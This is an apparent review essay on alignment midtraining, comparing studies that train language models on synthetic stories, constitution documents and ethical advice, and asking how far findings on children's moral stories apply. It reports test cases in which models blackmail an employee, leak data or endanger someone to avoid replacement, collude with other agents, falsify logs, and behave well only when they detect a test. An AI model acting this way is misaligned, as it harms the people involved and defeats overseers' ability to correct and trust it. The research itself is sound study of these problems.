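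Training on a large and carefully made collection of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, which is still far from safe. The reduction is the most impressive result for this kind of training, but it cannot be credited to the stories alone. An earlier mixture of more than 300 million tokens, which also included some stories, had already reduced the rate to 25 per cent.

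Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which feature of the stories matters. They believe the emphasis on psychological health helped, but accept that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked just as well.

A more basic problem is that Kutasov and colleagues' appendix reports no equivalent of the unrelated story that control groups heard in most of the experiments with children. An equivalent could be stories in which an AI repairs a pump and faces no moral choice. In the first experiment, the comparison model was not trained on the stories. In the second, adding 12,000 stories also added about 30 million tokens of text, and the researchers had found that larger collections of documents reduce blackmail. Some of the benefit could therefore come from having more text, or from fiction about AI of any kind.

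Another experiment suggests that the values in the texts do matter. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small models on advice and stories based either on Claude's constitution or on a morally neutral handbook about careful work. The constitutional material made models harder to trick into giving harmful answers, while the neutral material made them easier to trick.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the benefit would survive later training. They put four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning, and the three that had already trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage over the fourth. However, this experiment tested the constitution documents rather than the stories. The reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents had already encouraged, so training that rewards something else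 would be a harder test.

### Reasons against demonstrations

A story's narrator can explain why a character does the right thing. Kutasov and colleagues tested how much such reasons matter by comparing them with plain demonstrations, using example responses instead of stories.

They first generated scenarios much like the tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted the temptation. The model's average misalignment rate across three tests fell from 22 to 15 per cent, a surprisingly small drop given how similar the training scenarios were to the tests.

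To make better examples, the researchers gave the model that wrote the responses extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and admit uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training, so the instructions affected training only through the responses. The AI in the original responses often turned down the temptation without much discussion, while in the new ones it was more likely to consider its ethical obligations first. In one example, the AI points out that changing performance data would be falsifying records, then plans to object through proper channels. Training on the best set of these responses cut the rate to about 3 per cent.

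Giving reasons probably helped a good deal, but it may not explain the whole gap between 15 and 3 per cent, because the experiment didn't vary reasons alone. The extra instructions also asked for particular kinds of good conduct, including openness and deference to human decisions, so the actions in the two sets of examples may have differed as well as the explanations. The 3 per cent is also the best result from several sets of instructions compared on the same tests, and picking the best result this way tends to overstate how well those instructions work.

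The researchers' most efficient training material was a set of "difficult advice" conversations, in which the user faces the dilemma rather than the AI. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI helps them think it through. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid wants automatic defences to be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The AI takes the threat of attacks seriously but won't recommend how much of the network the defences should be able to affect. It asks why an earlier automatic response caused a blackout, and suggests ways to speed up human approval instead.

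Training on only 3 million tokens of such advice reduced the misalignment rate to about 1 per cent. Training on scenarios like those in the tests took about 85 million tokens to achieve the same result. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated check for misbehaviour, which matters more than its score on the original tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests, so its training had helped mainly in similar situations.

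Training on thousands of conversations about ethics can evidently do very little if the answers in them are mediocre. As a final step, a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers left this step out, the misalignment rate fell only from 22 to 19 per cent.

These results don't show that advice works better than stories, because the figures aren't comparable. The 22 per cent is an average over three tests of a finished Claude model, while the fall from 65 to 19 per cent with documents and stories was in the blackmail rate of a model at a much earlier stage of training. Still, there is some support from outside Anthropic for teaching through conversations. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (McDougall, Conmy and Nanda, 2026) found that training on example chats gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash positive traits that carried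 over to unfamiliar situations.

### Did science fiction cause the blackmail?

When Anthropic publicised this research, it said that the blackmail originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Many people thought the experiments had proved this. Kutasov and colleagues are more cautious, writing that models "most likely" learned what to expect of AI from science fiction.

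Critics object that stories about good AI could reduce blackmail even if stories about bad AI played no part in causing it. Training on advice about ethical dilemmas also reduced blackmail, but this doesn't show that the model resorted to blackmail because its pretraining data contained too little such advice.

The blackmail has other plausible sources. Novels and news reports contain plenty of people who do desperate things to keep their jobs, and a model could apply what it learned from them, since *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that stories about human characters can change how the Assistant behaves. The test also reads like the opening of a thriller. The emails mention an affair and a deadline, and an experienced reader of fiction would expect somebody to use the affair to stop what is due to happen at the deadline. A model that continues this plot as expected would choose blackmail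 even if it had never seen a story about an evil computer.

Defenders of Anthropic's explanation reply that the cause of a problem and its best cure can differ. The benefit of good stories shows that expectations from pretraining affect a model's behaviour even after later training. If good stories can shift those expectations, bad ones presumably can too. This makes the explanation more plausible, but the critics' point is still valid.

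Tice and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about the cause, because they removed writing about AI from the training data. The model trained without it chose the misaligned answer 31 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the model trained with it. However, they removed almost all discussion of AI, not only stories about hostile AI, and their models were too weak for a test like the one with Kyle's emails. A better experiment would remove only those stories from a much more capable model's training data and test whether the model blackmails Kyle.

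### When bad examples do no harm

In March 2026, Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI published *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which reported a largely negative result. They trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' texts about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), a second copy on the same number of texts about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, including with reinforcement learning on maths and coding, but left out safety training so that it couldn't hide the effect of the texts.

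On Tice and colleagues' two-choice questions, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the held-out questions.

The researchers then ran seven chat tests, which were less like the training texts. One used real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in which models were likely to deceive the user. On five of the seven, the models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same. The good examples led to better behaviour on a version of the blackmail test, while the bad examples led to better behaviour on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. More surprisingly, both models did at least as well on every chat test as the model with no added texts, so training on the bad examples apparently did no harm in these situations and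 sometimes helped.

In agentic tests, where the model carries out a task and could secretly break rules or cheat, the three models did not differ on average. The model trained on good examples was the least likely to collude with other AI agents or falsify logs, but it did worst on a task that involved checking a long document.

OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds of text make the ways an AI can go wrong more salient to the model, which might help it learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. Stories about AI behaving badly would then work as well as stories about AI behaving well, because both expose the model to the problem beforehand. The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis, and warn that the texts might also have made models better at detecting when they are being tested. A model that behaves well for that reason could behave worse when it doesn't detect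 a test.

Tice broadly accepted this reading. In most of OpenAI's tests, texts about bad AI had helped as much as texts about good AI, which suggested to Tice that most of the effect came from making the relevant ideas more prominent rather than from giving the model a good character to play. Tice also pointed out that the good examples had helped on some agentic tests that resembled them. The team had put the texts together in about three days to answer a narrow question, and Tice was confident that better ones would have more effect.

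### Why the results clash

The three studies differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain their results with certainty.

| | Tice and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added texts | Several types, matched to the test questions | Documents about Claude's constitution, plus stories | The same texts as Tice and colleagues |
| Compared with | No added texts, or texts about bad AI | No added texts, or documents without the stories | No added texts, or texts about bad AI |
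| Later training | Conversations, some about safety | Ordinary conversations; in one experiment, reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Reasoning, maths and coding, with no safety training |
| Tests | Two-choice questions | Blackmail, sabotage and framing someone | Two-choice questions, chat and agentic tasks |
| Effect of good examples | Large | Moderate to large | Small on the questions, none on average in agentic tasks |

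The findings of Tice and colleagues and OpenAI are largely compatible. Both found that the texts changed answers to questions much like the ones the texts covered. Only OpenAI also tested very different situations, where the effect mostly disappeared. This is the usual pattern of near transfer without far transfer.

The conflict with Anthropic's results is harder to resolve, since Kutasov and colleagues found that stories about ordinary conversations reduced blackmail. But the two companies' results on blackmail agree. OpenAI's model trained on good examples behaved better on that test than the model with no added texts, and the model trained on bad examples also did better, by a smaller margin. Kutasov and colleagues never tried bad examples, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from the AI's good behaviour and how much from raising the subject.

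Lowet and Kurzeja's experiment doesn't settle this either. Their neutral handbook contained no moral problems, so OpenAI's hypothesis also predicts that it wouldn't help. Stories in which an AI gives in to temptation would be a more informative comparison.

The quality of the texts probably matters too. Anthropic's researchers revised theirs repeatedly, based them on a detailed description of one character, and included that character's thoughts. They had also learned from the advice data how much the rewriting step could matter. OpenAI used other people's texts unchanged. Including the AI's reasons can't explain the whole difference, because Tice and colleagues' texts also explained why the AI rejected the other option.

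Later training may be just as important. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can follow a charter meant to share out work fairly or choose the cheapest crews. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 example decisions in which the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, so the documents had determined which rule it took from the examples.

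The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the AI broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking only about its values would not have revealed the change in its behaviour.

The documents also helped the models follow rules that the examples never demonstrated, but only to a limited extent. The largest model followed such rules in 53 per cent of cases, up from 19, while a smaller model rose only from 26 to 37 per cent. The benefit shrank in both models when Baines and colleagues replaced documents that showed an AI following these rules with documents that only described them. When they used reinforcement learning instead of example decisions, in a version where the model did not reason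 first, the charter documents made a difference of only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 with the examples.

This setting doesn't involve blackmail, and most of the results come from a single training run, but it offers a plausible explanation for the clash. Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with training that supported the same values. OpenAI followed its texts with training that rewarded correct answers to maths and coding problems, and this affected most chat scores more than the texts did. If a small amount of conflicting training can outweigh a large amount of text, documents and stories should help most when all later training supports the same values. Developers can't easily guarantee this, because a model rewarded for finishing tasks may also learn that taking shortcuts earns rewards.

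Another possibility is that OpenAI added its texts too late. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person comments on right and wrong into about a tenth of the documents a model saw. The model made better choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments when the comments appeared from the start of pretraining, but not when they came only at the end. In Tice and colleagues' base models, by contrast, late texts had the larger effect, although after the further training the model that had seen good examples throughout did slightly better than the others. Minder and colleagues' dilemmas were further from the training texts, so perhaps late additions are enough for familiar problems but not for new ones. This is only a guess, because the two teams also used different kinds of text.

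Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic write that they can't rule out that Claude would do something harmful on its own in situations their tests missed. They also accept that their methods may work less well as models become more capable. The improvements on blackmail, sabotage and framing are real, but they cover only a few situations and are a poor guide to how a model will behave in untested ones.

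More capable models might also react to the stories differently. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that such models will recognise the stories as machine-written texts that nothing else in their training data mentions. They might then conclude that their developers tried to manipulate them, and come to distrust those developers. In the discussion of the essay, a defender of the method replied that developers could openly tell the model that the stories are synthetic and explain what they are for. The defender also cited a 2025 experiment by Slocum and colleagues in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to how well such training worked. That result is reassuring about current models, but the essay is concerned with later ones, which may be much better at working out where a text came from and why somebody wanted them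 to learn it.

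## Whose traits a model takes from a story, and how plainly the lesson must be put

Developers who write stories about well-behaved AI expect a model to learn from AI characters. But most fiction is about people, and pretraining data includes an enormous amount of it. If the Assistant also picks up habits from human characters, anyone who worries only about films with murderous computers is overlooking most of what could influence it.

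*Story Imprinting*, published in September 2026, reports the most direct experiments on this question. The researchers had a language model write conversations in which one person helps another with an everyday problem, then had a model turn each one into a short story by adding narration. They trained a model on examples in which a user asks for a story and the Assistant replies with one, so the training taught it only to write such stories on request. They then gave it ordinary questions and conversations, without asking for a story or telling it to play a part, and checked whether the characters' traits appeared in its replies.

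### A dislike that nobody mentions

In one experiment, stories show a helper's feelings about a task only through body language. The helper assists someone with a spreadsheet, or comforts someone after a painful event such as losing a job. The advice is always good, and the helper never says whether the task is enjoyable, but in some stories the helper's fingers freeze over the keyboard when a spreadsheet comes up. Two other models checked the narration, and the researchers discarded any story in which either found an outright statement of preference.

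The researchers made three sets of 4,000 stories. Helpers in one set seem to like spreadsheets and dislike giving emotional support, and helpers in another seem to feel the opposite. In the third, neutral set, the narration gives no sign of either preference. The researchers trained copies of the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6 on each set, then offered the copies pairs of tasks and asked which they would rather do. The table shows how often, in per cent, the copies chose the first task in each pair.

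| Choice | Before training | Neutral stories | Helper likes spreadsheets | Helper dislikes spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets or emotional support | 36 | 43 | 66 | 16 |
| Logic puzzles or comforting books and films | 38 | 36 | 61 | 32 |

No character in the stories states a preference or turns a task down, so the model can't have copied a phrase. It apparently inferred an attitude from posture and gestures, then expressed it as an explicit choice.

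The stories about disliking spreadsheets also showed helpers who enjoyed giving emotional support, so the fall to 16 per cent may reflect a new liking for emotional support as much as a dislike of spreadsheets. The choice also had no downside for the model, and the researchers did not report whether its help with spreadsheets got worse.

In a similar experiment with Latin and botany, the effect was weaker for less closely related subjects. A model trained on stories about helpers who liked Latin chose it over botany 81 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for a model trained on stories about helpers who disliked it. The gap was almost as large for Ancient Greek against zoology (84 and 28 per cent), but much smaller for linguistics against geology (77 and 62 per cent).

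When the spreadsheet experiment was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, even the neutral stories pushed the model well away from spreadsheets, and the researchers don't know why. Because stories meant to have no effect can evidently have one, it is a bigger problem that Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic did not compare their stories about a level-headed AI with neutral ones.

Harmful traits can carry over too. In another experiment, fewer than 2 per cent of the stories showed a helpful character giving subtly bad advice after rude treatment. GPT-4.1 then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. It may have given some of that advice because it was giving in to an annoyed user. In a test that avoided this problem by using fixed messages, GPT-4.1 gave almost no bad advice after so few bad examples, though Kimi-K2.6 gave some.

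### Bees, crows and the affinity effect

To find out which characters have the most influence, the researchers trained a model on 8,000 stories. Half have a friendly, helpful character, and half have a dismissive one who wants to get out of the conversation. In half the stories of each kind, somebody tells this character not to do something. The helpful character then starts working facts about bees into every reply, while the dismissive one starts working in facts about crows.

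The researchers chose silly habits so that they could tell where a model had learned them. If a user planning a barbecue rules out hot dogs and the Assistant starts talking about beehives, it almost certainly learned this from the stories about helpful characters. They also trained models on a version with the animals swapped, in case one animal was easier to learn.

The Assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 per cent, a difference called the affinity effect. The gap was much smaller, about 30 per cent against 20 per cent, when the other character was a polite person asking for help instead of a dismissive one.

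The model had also learned the dismissive characters' habit, which became the more common one when the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive. They then created a rival who was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply in French. The more of these features they told the model to adopt, the more often it generally showed that character's animal habit. The affinity effect also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained before it saw the stories, once example conversations prompted it to act as a helpful assistant. So the effect doesn't depend on the training that normally produces the Assistant.

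It is harder to say which resemblances matter. A dismissive character is less pleasant than a helpful one, but it also gives shorter answers and avoids the question. The characters may also have differed in ways nobody intended, because a language model wrote them.

### The Yale sweatshirt

The researchers avoided this problem by changing a single detail. They generated stories in which the helper's mug or sweatshirt carried a blank in place of a university's name, then filled in either elite universities such as Yale and Cambridge or less prestigious ones such as Wichita State. Helpers from one group talked about otters when somebody was confused, and helpers from the other talked about octopuses. A second version swapped the animals.

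GPT-4.1 adopted the elite helpers' habit in 49.6 per cent of conversations and the other helpers' habit in 21.7 per cent. The elite habit was more common in all six versions tested, which used different animals and amounts of narration, but the gap ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. Kimi-K2.6 adopted the two habits in 45 and 13 per cent of conversations at one training setting, but in 27 and 23 per cent when each training step changed the model more. These results support the direction of the effect fairly well but leave its size uncertain.

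University names affected opinions too. In another set of stories, one character argues for prioritising either future generations or people alive today. GPT-4.1 favoured future generations in 55 per cent of its answers to open questions when the elite characters had argued for them, compared with 21 per cent when the elite characters had argued for people alive today.

The model also had to recommend one of two charities. Before training, it recommended the future-focused one 16 per cent of the time. After training, it did so 72 per cent of the time when elite characters had argued for the future, 45 per cent when they had argued for the present, and 69 per cent when the characters' universities were unrelated to the side they argued. Training on these debates changed the recommendations more than the university names did, even though the stories were split evenly between the two sides.

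*Story Imprinting* leaves open why a chatbot would take after people from Yale. Perhaps the chatbot resembles them in other ways, such as in knowing a lot about technical subjects. It might also defer to prestigious sources, but Slocum and colleagues found that a source's credibility makes little difference, which counts against this.

If the affinity effect holds in ordinary training, an obvious villain may do less harm than a likeable expert with one bad habit. Good examples should likewise have more influence when the character who sets them is helpful and polite.

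That condition may well not hold. These stories have hardly any plot, and each set repeats the same few traits thousands of times. In real training, a lot of other text surrounds any story. Simple triggered habits survived when the researchers mixed their stories with ordinary chat data. But in the test on a model that had only been pretrained, mixing the stories with text like that used in pretraining made the effect substantially weaker.

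In preliminary experiments, stories about AI characters did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans did. This suggests that how a character behaves matters more than whether it is a machine. However, the researchers give no figures, and a preliminary test could easily miss a moderate difference.

### Forty thousand stories about benevolent beings

Stories written to improve a model's character have sometimes done surprisingly little. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Aaron describes his collection of 5,000 AI-generated novels that retell existing plots. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion who doesn't turn evil. His next project was a set of stories about an invented kind of angelic being that loves humanity and keeps to Anthropic's constitution under pressure. He planned to train a model on the stories and then tell it that it was one of these beings,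 but wrote that he didn't really expect this to work.

The finished collection has about 40,000 stories of roughly 10,000 words each. Their settings range from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression, and the beings appear as advisers, village elders or members of a household. Each story illustrates three principles from the constitution.

Tice and colleagues tested both collections by adding either 5,219 novels (881 million tokens) or 28,872 of the stories about benevolent beings (346 million tokens) to a model's midtraining. Neither worked nearly as well as their own short documents about AI systems resisting temptation, even though the novels contained far more text than the short documents, which came to about 500 million tokens. With the short documents, a model chose the misaligned answer about 2 per cent of the time on the questions they covered and 1 per cent on the held-out ones.

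Telling the model that it was one of the benevolent beings lowered its misalignment rate compared with a model trained on neither collection. But this comparison overstates the stories' effect, because Tice and colleagues had also removed nearly all writing about AI from the story-trained model's other data, which lowers the rate even without any stories.

A researcher at Geodesic, the group that ran these experiments, thought the stories did worse because, for their length, they contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the beings should behave as the short documents did. A novelist also has to describe the weather, the journey and the other characters. If the estimate is right, the 346 million tokens of stories contained about as much direct guidance as 17 million tokens of the short documents. The maker of the stories reached a similar view, and now suspects that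 a model would learn more from something as simple and repetitive as a cartoon for toddlers.

The short documents also matched the test questions more closely. A story about an honest village elder has little in common with a question about an AI designing its successor, and Tice and colleagues suggest that generalising from one to the other may have been too hard for such small models. The short documents were about AI systems, while the stories were about benevolent beings, so the experiment did not compare two ways of teaching the same lesson. To test the effect of density alone, someone could train a model on a twentieth of the short documents. If it did as badly as the story-trained models, density would be enough to explain the difference.

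The spreadsheet experiment shows that a lesson doesn't have to be explicit, since its stories never stated the helper's preference and the Assistant still picked it up. However, those stories were short, and all showed the same sort of person in the same sort of situation. The stories about bees and crows totalled only about 5.5 million tokens, roughly a sixtieth of the collection about benevolent beings. Perhaps a model can learn from hints as long as they are frequent and consistent. The researchers also trained finished chat models on nothing but these short stories, whereas the long stories made up only about 1% of the midtraining text.

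### Giving the model the reasons

A developer can state the lesson directly, without a story. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification, a text like Claude's constitution, before training them on example conversations. They added the first step because examples alone can support more than one lesson.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that learns from examples in which the Assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. This preference could mean that the Assistant values cheap, widely available things, that it values American ones, or only that it likes cream cheese. Li and colleagues wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American values. They trained a separate model on documents about each, then trained both on the same cheese examples.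 The model taught the affordability explanation came to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the other gave more pro-American answers about politics and culture.

They then used a test much like the one in which Claude could blackmail Kyle, except that the model could leak data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. With documents and example conversations together, misalignment rates fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Without the documents, example conversations that included the Assistant's reasoning lowered the rates to 48 and 14 per cent.

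The benefit carried over from short, simple conversations to a very different kind of task. The task's subject was closer to the training, though, because Li and colleagues had written the specification to discourage self-preservation at any cost, drawing on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The documents' advantage also disappeared when the second model saw many more examples with reasoning, because its misalignment rate then fell close to zero with or without them.

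Explaining the reasons for rules helped the models interpret them. Li and colleagues compared a specification of five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained each rule and one that added more detailed sub-rules. With the bare rules, one model twisted its own safety rules to justify harmful actions 20 per cent of the time. Sub-rules reduced this to 12 per cent and explanations to 2 per cent. Both longer versions also reduced misalignment overall.

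Minder and colleagues put the lesson even more plainly, in short comments on right and wrong that they added to pretraining texts. A model wrote each comment in the first person, as the Assistant, after reading a constitution and part of a document. The comments averaged 53 tokens, or two or three sentences, and had no plot. The researchers annotated equal amounts of harmful and harmless text so that a model trained on it would not associate moral thinking only with terrible things.

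The benefit was greater in the larger experiment. On unfamiliar moral dilemmas, a model with 3 billion adjustable numbers made the risky choice 18 percentage points less often if it had seen the comments from the start. For a smaller model trained on a fifth as much text, the benefit was only about 2 points. If this trend continues, small experiments may underestimate the effect of such comments, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The researchers measured which option the model gave a higher probability instead of letting it answer freely, because small models often hedge or refuse.

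Who makes the comment may matter. Third-person comments did little to help the smaller model follow the constitution. This is hard to reconcile with *Story Imprinting*, in which third-person narration alone changed the Assistant's preferences. The results may differ because *Story Imprinting* used its stories on finished chat models, which already had an Assistant to take on the traits.

Later training also had to match the comments, because the model made safer choices in the dilemmas only when its example conversations included moral reflections in the same style. In an earlier and smaller version of the experiment, Minder, Jiao and colleagues found that changing only the marker that opens the Assistant's turn removed the comments' protection against attempts to trick the model into harmful answers. The marker mattered much less in the full study. The values a model learns in pretraining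 may therefore have little effect unless later training carries them over to the Assistant.

Minder and colleagues tested whether the Assistant had adopted them by removing every example conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model still cited that article about a fifth as often as it would have with those conversations included, while a model that had never seen the comments did not cite it at all. Pretraining had clearly influenced the Assistant, but citing a principle is closer to stating the moral of a story than to acting on it.

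### Playing a part or believing it

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether models that play historical figures believe the figures' opinions or only voice them, as an actor can. Darwin, for example, would have accepted the false claim that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. A model playing Darwin will also make this claim, but may still treat it as false internally.

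The researchers used 15 characters, ten of them real people and five typical of their era. They trained some models on 300 answers written in character. They gave others deeper character training, first using a short constitution that described the character's voice and worldview, then using descriptions the model wrote of itself as that character. For comparison, they also trained models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour that makes a model misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment.

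In one test, Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a false claim into the model's reply and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it. They also used a truth probe, a statistical tool that estimates from a model's internal activity whether it is treating a statement as true. They scaled the probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. The table shows results for the larger of the two models that went through all three kinds of training.

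| Training | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from it | Shift towards "true" on the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Deeper character training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

Models trained on answers in character were convincing in conversation, but usually backed down when challenged on false claims. They defended 65 per cent of true claims that the character would also have accepted, so they weren't giving way on everything. They often stayed in character while withdrawing a false claim, so they hadn't simply forgotten the character. Deeper training made the models much more committed. Emergent misalignment changed the probe scores most, but its results are not strictly comparable with the others because those models faced different false claims, including denials of historical atrocities.

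The probe may measure how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. Its scores predicted which claims a model would defend, but only weakly (an average correlation of 0.21). The case for a difference between performing and believing therefore depends mainly on the probe and the two tests of behaviour taken together.

These experiments concerned facts, not values, and none of the models was trained on stories. The role-playing models were also told to stay in character during the tests, whereas the Assistant in *Story Imprinting* showed its new habits without any such instruction. Acting is therefore a less likely explanation for those habits, but the result doesn't show how stable the model's new views are. For example, a model that recommends a charity for future generations because of a character in a Yale sweatshirt might withdraw that recommendation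 as soon as someone asks whether it is sure.

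## How far findings about children apply to language models

Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, thinks developers should at least teach models to be good the way people teach each other. She told Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, that skipping that step "seems kind of crazy". Developers could borrow from decades of experiments with children if training a model is enough like bringing up a child. Otherwise, finding that a story gets five-year-olds to admit what they did may not help developers keep a model honest.

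### A bedtime story and a training set

In most of the story experiments, each child heard one story once. Anthropic has 12,000 stories about a level-headed AI, which would take a child almost 33 years to hear at one a night. Training also differs from listening, because it adjusts a model's parameters to predict the story better, so the model learns to write the story.

Children bring their own motives to a story. A five-year-old wants to keep her stickers and stay out of trouble, and she may want to please the adult who has just read to her. A model learning to predict a story has no possessions to lose and no adult to please. Later training gives the Assistant something like preferences, and some models can detect that they are being tested, but behaving well for that reason is different from wanting someone's approval.

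Researchers who study language models have a big advantage over those who study children, because they can make identical copies of a model, train each on different stories and give every copy the same thousand tests. A psychologist who has read a child "Pinocchio" can't erase her memory of it before testing the effect of a story about George Washington.

### Five apparent parallels

A model's progress during training may look like a child's development, but *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) argues that this resemblance alone doesn't show that the same process is at work. Better evidence comes from changing the training and checking whether the result changes as a theory predicts. If moral stories work through the same mechanism in children and models, the same change to a story would affect both in the same way and for the same reason.

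The closest apparent parallel is that both children and models seem to learn more from characters who resemble them. But children in the Toronto experiment seemed to benefit from characters being human, while for models a character's helpful disposition seemed to matter more than whether it was an AI. *Story Imprinting* also cites work by Grosse and colleagues (2023), who traced a model's answers back to its training data. When an assistant said it did not want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in a desert, who had little in common with the assistant except the predicament.

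The proposed explanations differ too. Ganea thinks children have to see a character as like themselves before they apply the lesson. *Story Imprinting* suggests that when a model's internal state during a chat resembles its state at some point in a story, whatever came next in the story becomes more likely, which requires no sense of self. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model trained on documents about Claude's constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thought than when asked what it thought itself, whereas a five-year-old knows who she is without training. The evidence here supports only a superficial similarity between children and models.

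The same is true of good and bad examples, partly because the two fields mean different things by a bad example. In a cautionary tale for children, the liar suffers for lying. In the texts that Tice and colleagues wrote and OpenAI reused, an AI gives in to temptation, and the researchers did not vary whether it suffered afterwards. Stories in which honesty is rewarded usually worked better with children than stories in which lying is punished, perhaps because they reassured children that confessing was safe. That reassurance can't explain why a model picks one written option over another. In most of OpenAI's chat tests, bad examples helped about as much as good ones.

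Children and language models might both benefit from seeing the temptation. Tice and colleagues point out that the AI in their good examples often considers the wrong action before rejecting it, whereas a model trained on almost no writing about AI has had little exposure to the problem. In Singapore, some children confessed after hearing about a boy who did something wrong and never owned up. Perhaps a story whose hero is never tempted teaches either audience very little, but nobody has tested this with both.

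The most promising parallel between children and language models is the effect of stating reasons. Children who explained events in a story were better at finding its lesson than children who were told the moral, and Claude misbehaved less after training on answers that gave ethical reasons than after training on answers that gave few such reasons. Both learners produce reasons, since the children say them aloud and training makes the model more likely to write them. But the model learned to reproduce somebody else's reasons instead of coming up with its own as the children did.

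There is also good reason to distrust a model's explanations. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) argues that developers reward answers that sound ethical, so models learn to talk about human rights and universal principles whether or not they have adopted them. This is a serious objection to judging a model by what it says, but it applies less to Kutasov and colleagues, who counted how often the model chose blackmail or sabotage. Explaining improved children's understanding, but nobody has shown that it improved their behaviour. Because the same outcome has not been shown in both children and models, this similarity too is only superficial.

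Children and models both apply a lesson most readily to situations like the one in which they learned it. Almost anything that learns from examples does this, so the similarity reveals little about how the learning works. Both can also endorse a rule and then break it, but the Turkish children lied to get a prize, while the model broke its charter because it was following examples that contradicted it.

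Models may sometimes transfer a lesson further than children do. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a small model that helped with any request and trained it on 1,000 examples. Half were ordinary helpful answers, and half were ethical responses to one kind of harmful request, such as harassment. The researchers removed any of these ethical responses that also involved a second kind they wanted to test, such as help with weapons. The model became safer on a wide range of harmful requests, including the kinds they had removed. Eight-year-olds, by contrast, struggled to apply the lesson of a story about extra change to one about sweets. The comparison is imperfect because the model learned from example answers rather than stories, and the tests were still harmful requests in a chat.

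The findings on repetition and persistence conflict. Three years of character programmes in American schools made little difference, but some children still divided prizes in a new way several weeks after one short story. With models, larger collections of documents generally worked better. Unlike a child, who can forget a story as time passes, a model loses a lesson only through further training.

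Timing also doesn't obviously matter for models in the way it does for children. Tice and colleagues showed one version of their model good examples throughout pretraining, and another version about a tenth as many, all in a short final stage. After further training, the second version chose the misaligned answer only slightly more often (15 per cent against 13). The final stage would correspond to about 12 days of an eighteen-year childhood, and few parents would expect teaching honesty only in those days to work nearly as well as teaching it throughout.

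### Is training a kind of upbringing?

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that instead of programming an adult mind, people could build a simpler "child machine" and educate it. *Formal Raising* (2026) points out that he also expected the teacher might not fully understand what was happening inside the machine. Developers who train language models today are in much the same position. *Formal Raising* takes from Turing the idea that intelligence can develop through a structured process, but it does not recommend that developers copy childhood literally.

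Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, come closer to recommending that. (Roland Aydin is not the Aydin behind the Turkish experiment with "Pinocchio".) They want training text to teach values from the first word. The model would see a first-person account of somebody reading *Moby Dick* instead of the bare text, and a kind grandfather's explanation of how to look after a forest instead of an encyclopaedia entry on forestry. The texts would start with simple definitions of honesty and build up to hard dilemmas in medicine and law. Aydin and colleagues warn against relying too much on human comparisons, but argue that humans are the only known example of a generally intelligent organism being given values.

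The proposal came without experiments, and later results on parts of it are mixed. Starting early helped in Minder and colleagues' experiment but made little difference in Tice and colleagues'. The stories in *Story Imprinting* worked without a first-person narrator.

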